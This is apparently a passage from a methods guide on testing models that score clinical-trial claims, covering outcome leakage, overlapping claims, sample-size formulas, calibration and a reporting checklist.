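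Tests on past data can include some claims only because of how they turned out. Suppose a team in 2026 collects trials that have already ended, and one of them had a planned end date of 2030. That trial must have stopped early, so its planned date reveals the outcome. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test.

### Claims that share patients or studies

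Ten claims based on one trial don't provide ten independent tests. In the replication study that used 13 definitions of success, 55.1% of 274 claims replicated when each claim counted equally, but the rate fell to 49.3% when each of the 164 papers counted equally.

Overlap also makes results look more certain than they are. If claims come in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, the effective number of claims for estimating a success rate is

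N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Gartlehner and colleagues made 160 partial bodies of evidence from 50 full ones, an average of 3.2 from each. If partial bodies from the same full one had a correlation of 0.5, the 160 would carry about as much information as 76 independent ones.

A worse problem arises when related claims appear in both the training and test data. Fezzi trained a simple text model on some trials and tested it on others. Its AUROC was 0.667 with a random split, and no higher than 0.597 when the model could not learn from other trials of the same drug programme or from the test period.

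A team can find overlapping claims by listing the trial numbers, drugs and patient datasets behind each one. It should then keep each group of overlapping claims on one side of any split and calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole groups, as Koyun did with trials. If the interval is much wider than it was without grouping, the claims were not independent.

### How many outcomes a test needs

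For a correlation r, the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level is about

n = (2.80 / arctanh(r))² + 3

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. Detecting a correlation of 0.15, about the size of the one between DrugKLM's scores and survival, takes about 346 pairs.

| Aim | Independent outcomes needed |
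|---|---|
| Detect a correlation of 0.15 | About 346 |
| Detect a correlation of 0.30 | About 85 |
| Measure an AUROC of 0.65 to within 0.05 either way | About 460, half of them true claims |
| Measure a success rate of 60% in one band of scores to within 10 points either way | About 90 in that band |

Selection increases the number of outcomes the test needs. When it shrinks a correlation from 0.30 to 0.16, as in the example above, the test needs about 320 outcomes instead of 85.

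Checking calibration takes many outcomes because each band of scores needs its own set. Suppose a team has 30 claims with scores near 0.7, and 18 of them prove true. The observed rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 75%. This result is compatible with perfect calibration, but also with scores that are 25 points too high.

A team that sees 20 trial results a year would need 17 years to collect 346. It could pool outcomes with other teams that use the same frozen scorer, or choose outcomes that arrive sooner, such as laboratory replications. It could also start with existing trials from after the model's training cutoff and treat the result as provisional. Whichever it chooses, it should work out the sample size before scoring anything, because a test with 40 outcomes can reveal only very large differences.

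### Reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Confidence in an answer, strength of evidence or chance of an outcome |
| Outcome | The exact definition, threshold and deadline, and how unclear results count |
| Claims | How the team chose them, and how many have outcomes at each level of the score |
| Scorer | Rubric, prompt, model version, settings and number of runs, with the date the team froze them |
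| Evidence | The date of every source, and any field that could have changed after the outcome |
| Memory | The model's cutoff and release dates, the dates of the outcomes, and the result of a recognition test |
| Overlap | Shared patients, trials, drugs or datasets, both between claims and between evidence and outcomes |
| Baselines | The average success rate, a simple count or formula, and the same model without the key evidence |
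| Repeatability | The spread of scores for the same claim across runs |
| Ranking | AUROC or a rank correlation, with an interval that allows for overlap |
| Calibration | Observed success rate and number of claims in each band, plus the Brier score |
| Recalibration | Which claims the team used to fit the map, and results on different claims |
| Changes | Every version of the prompt or rubric the team tried, including those that did worse |
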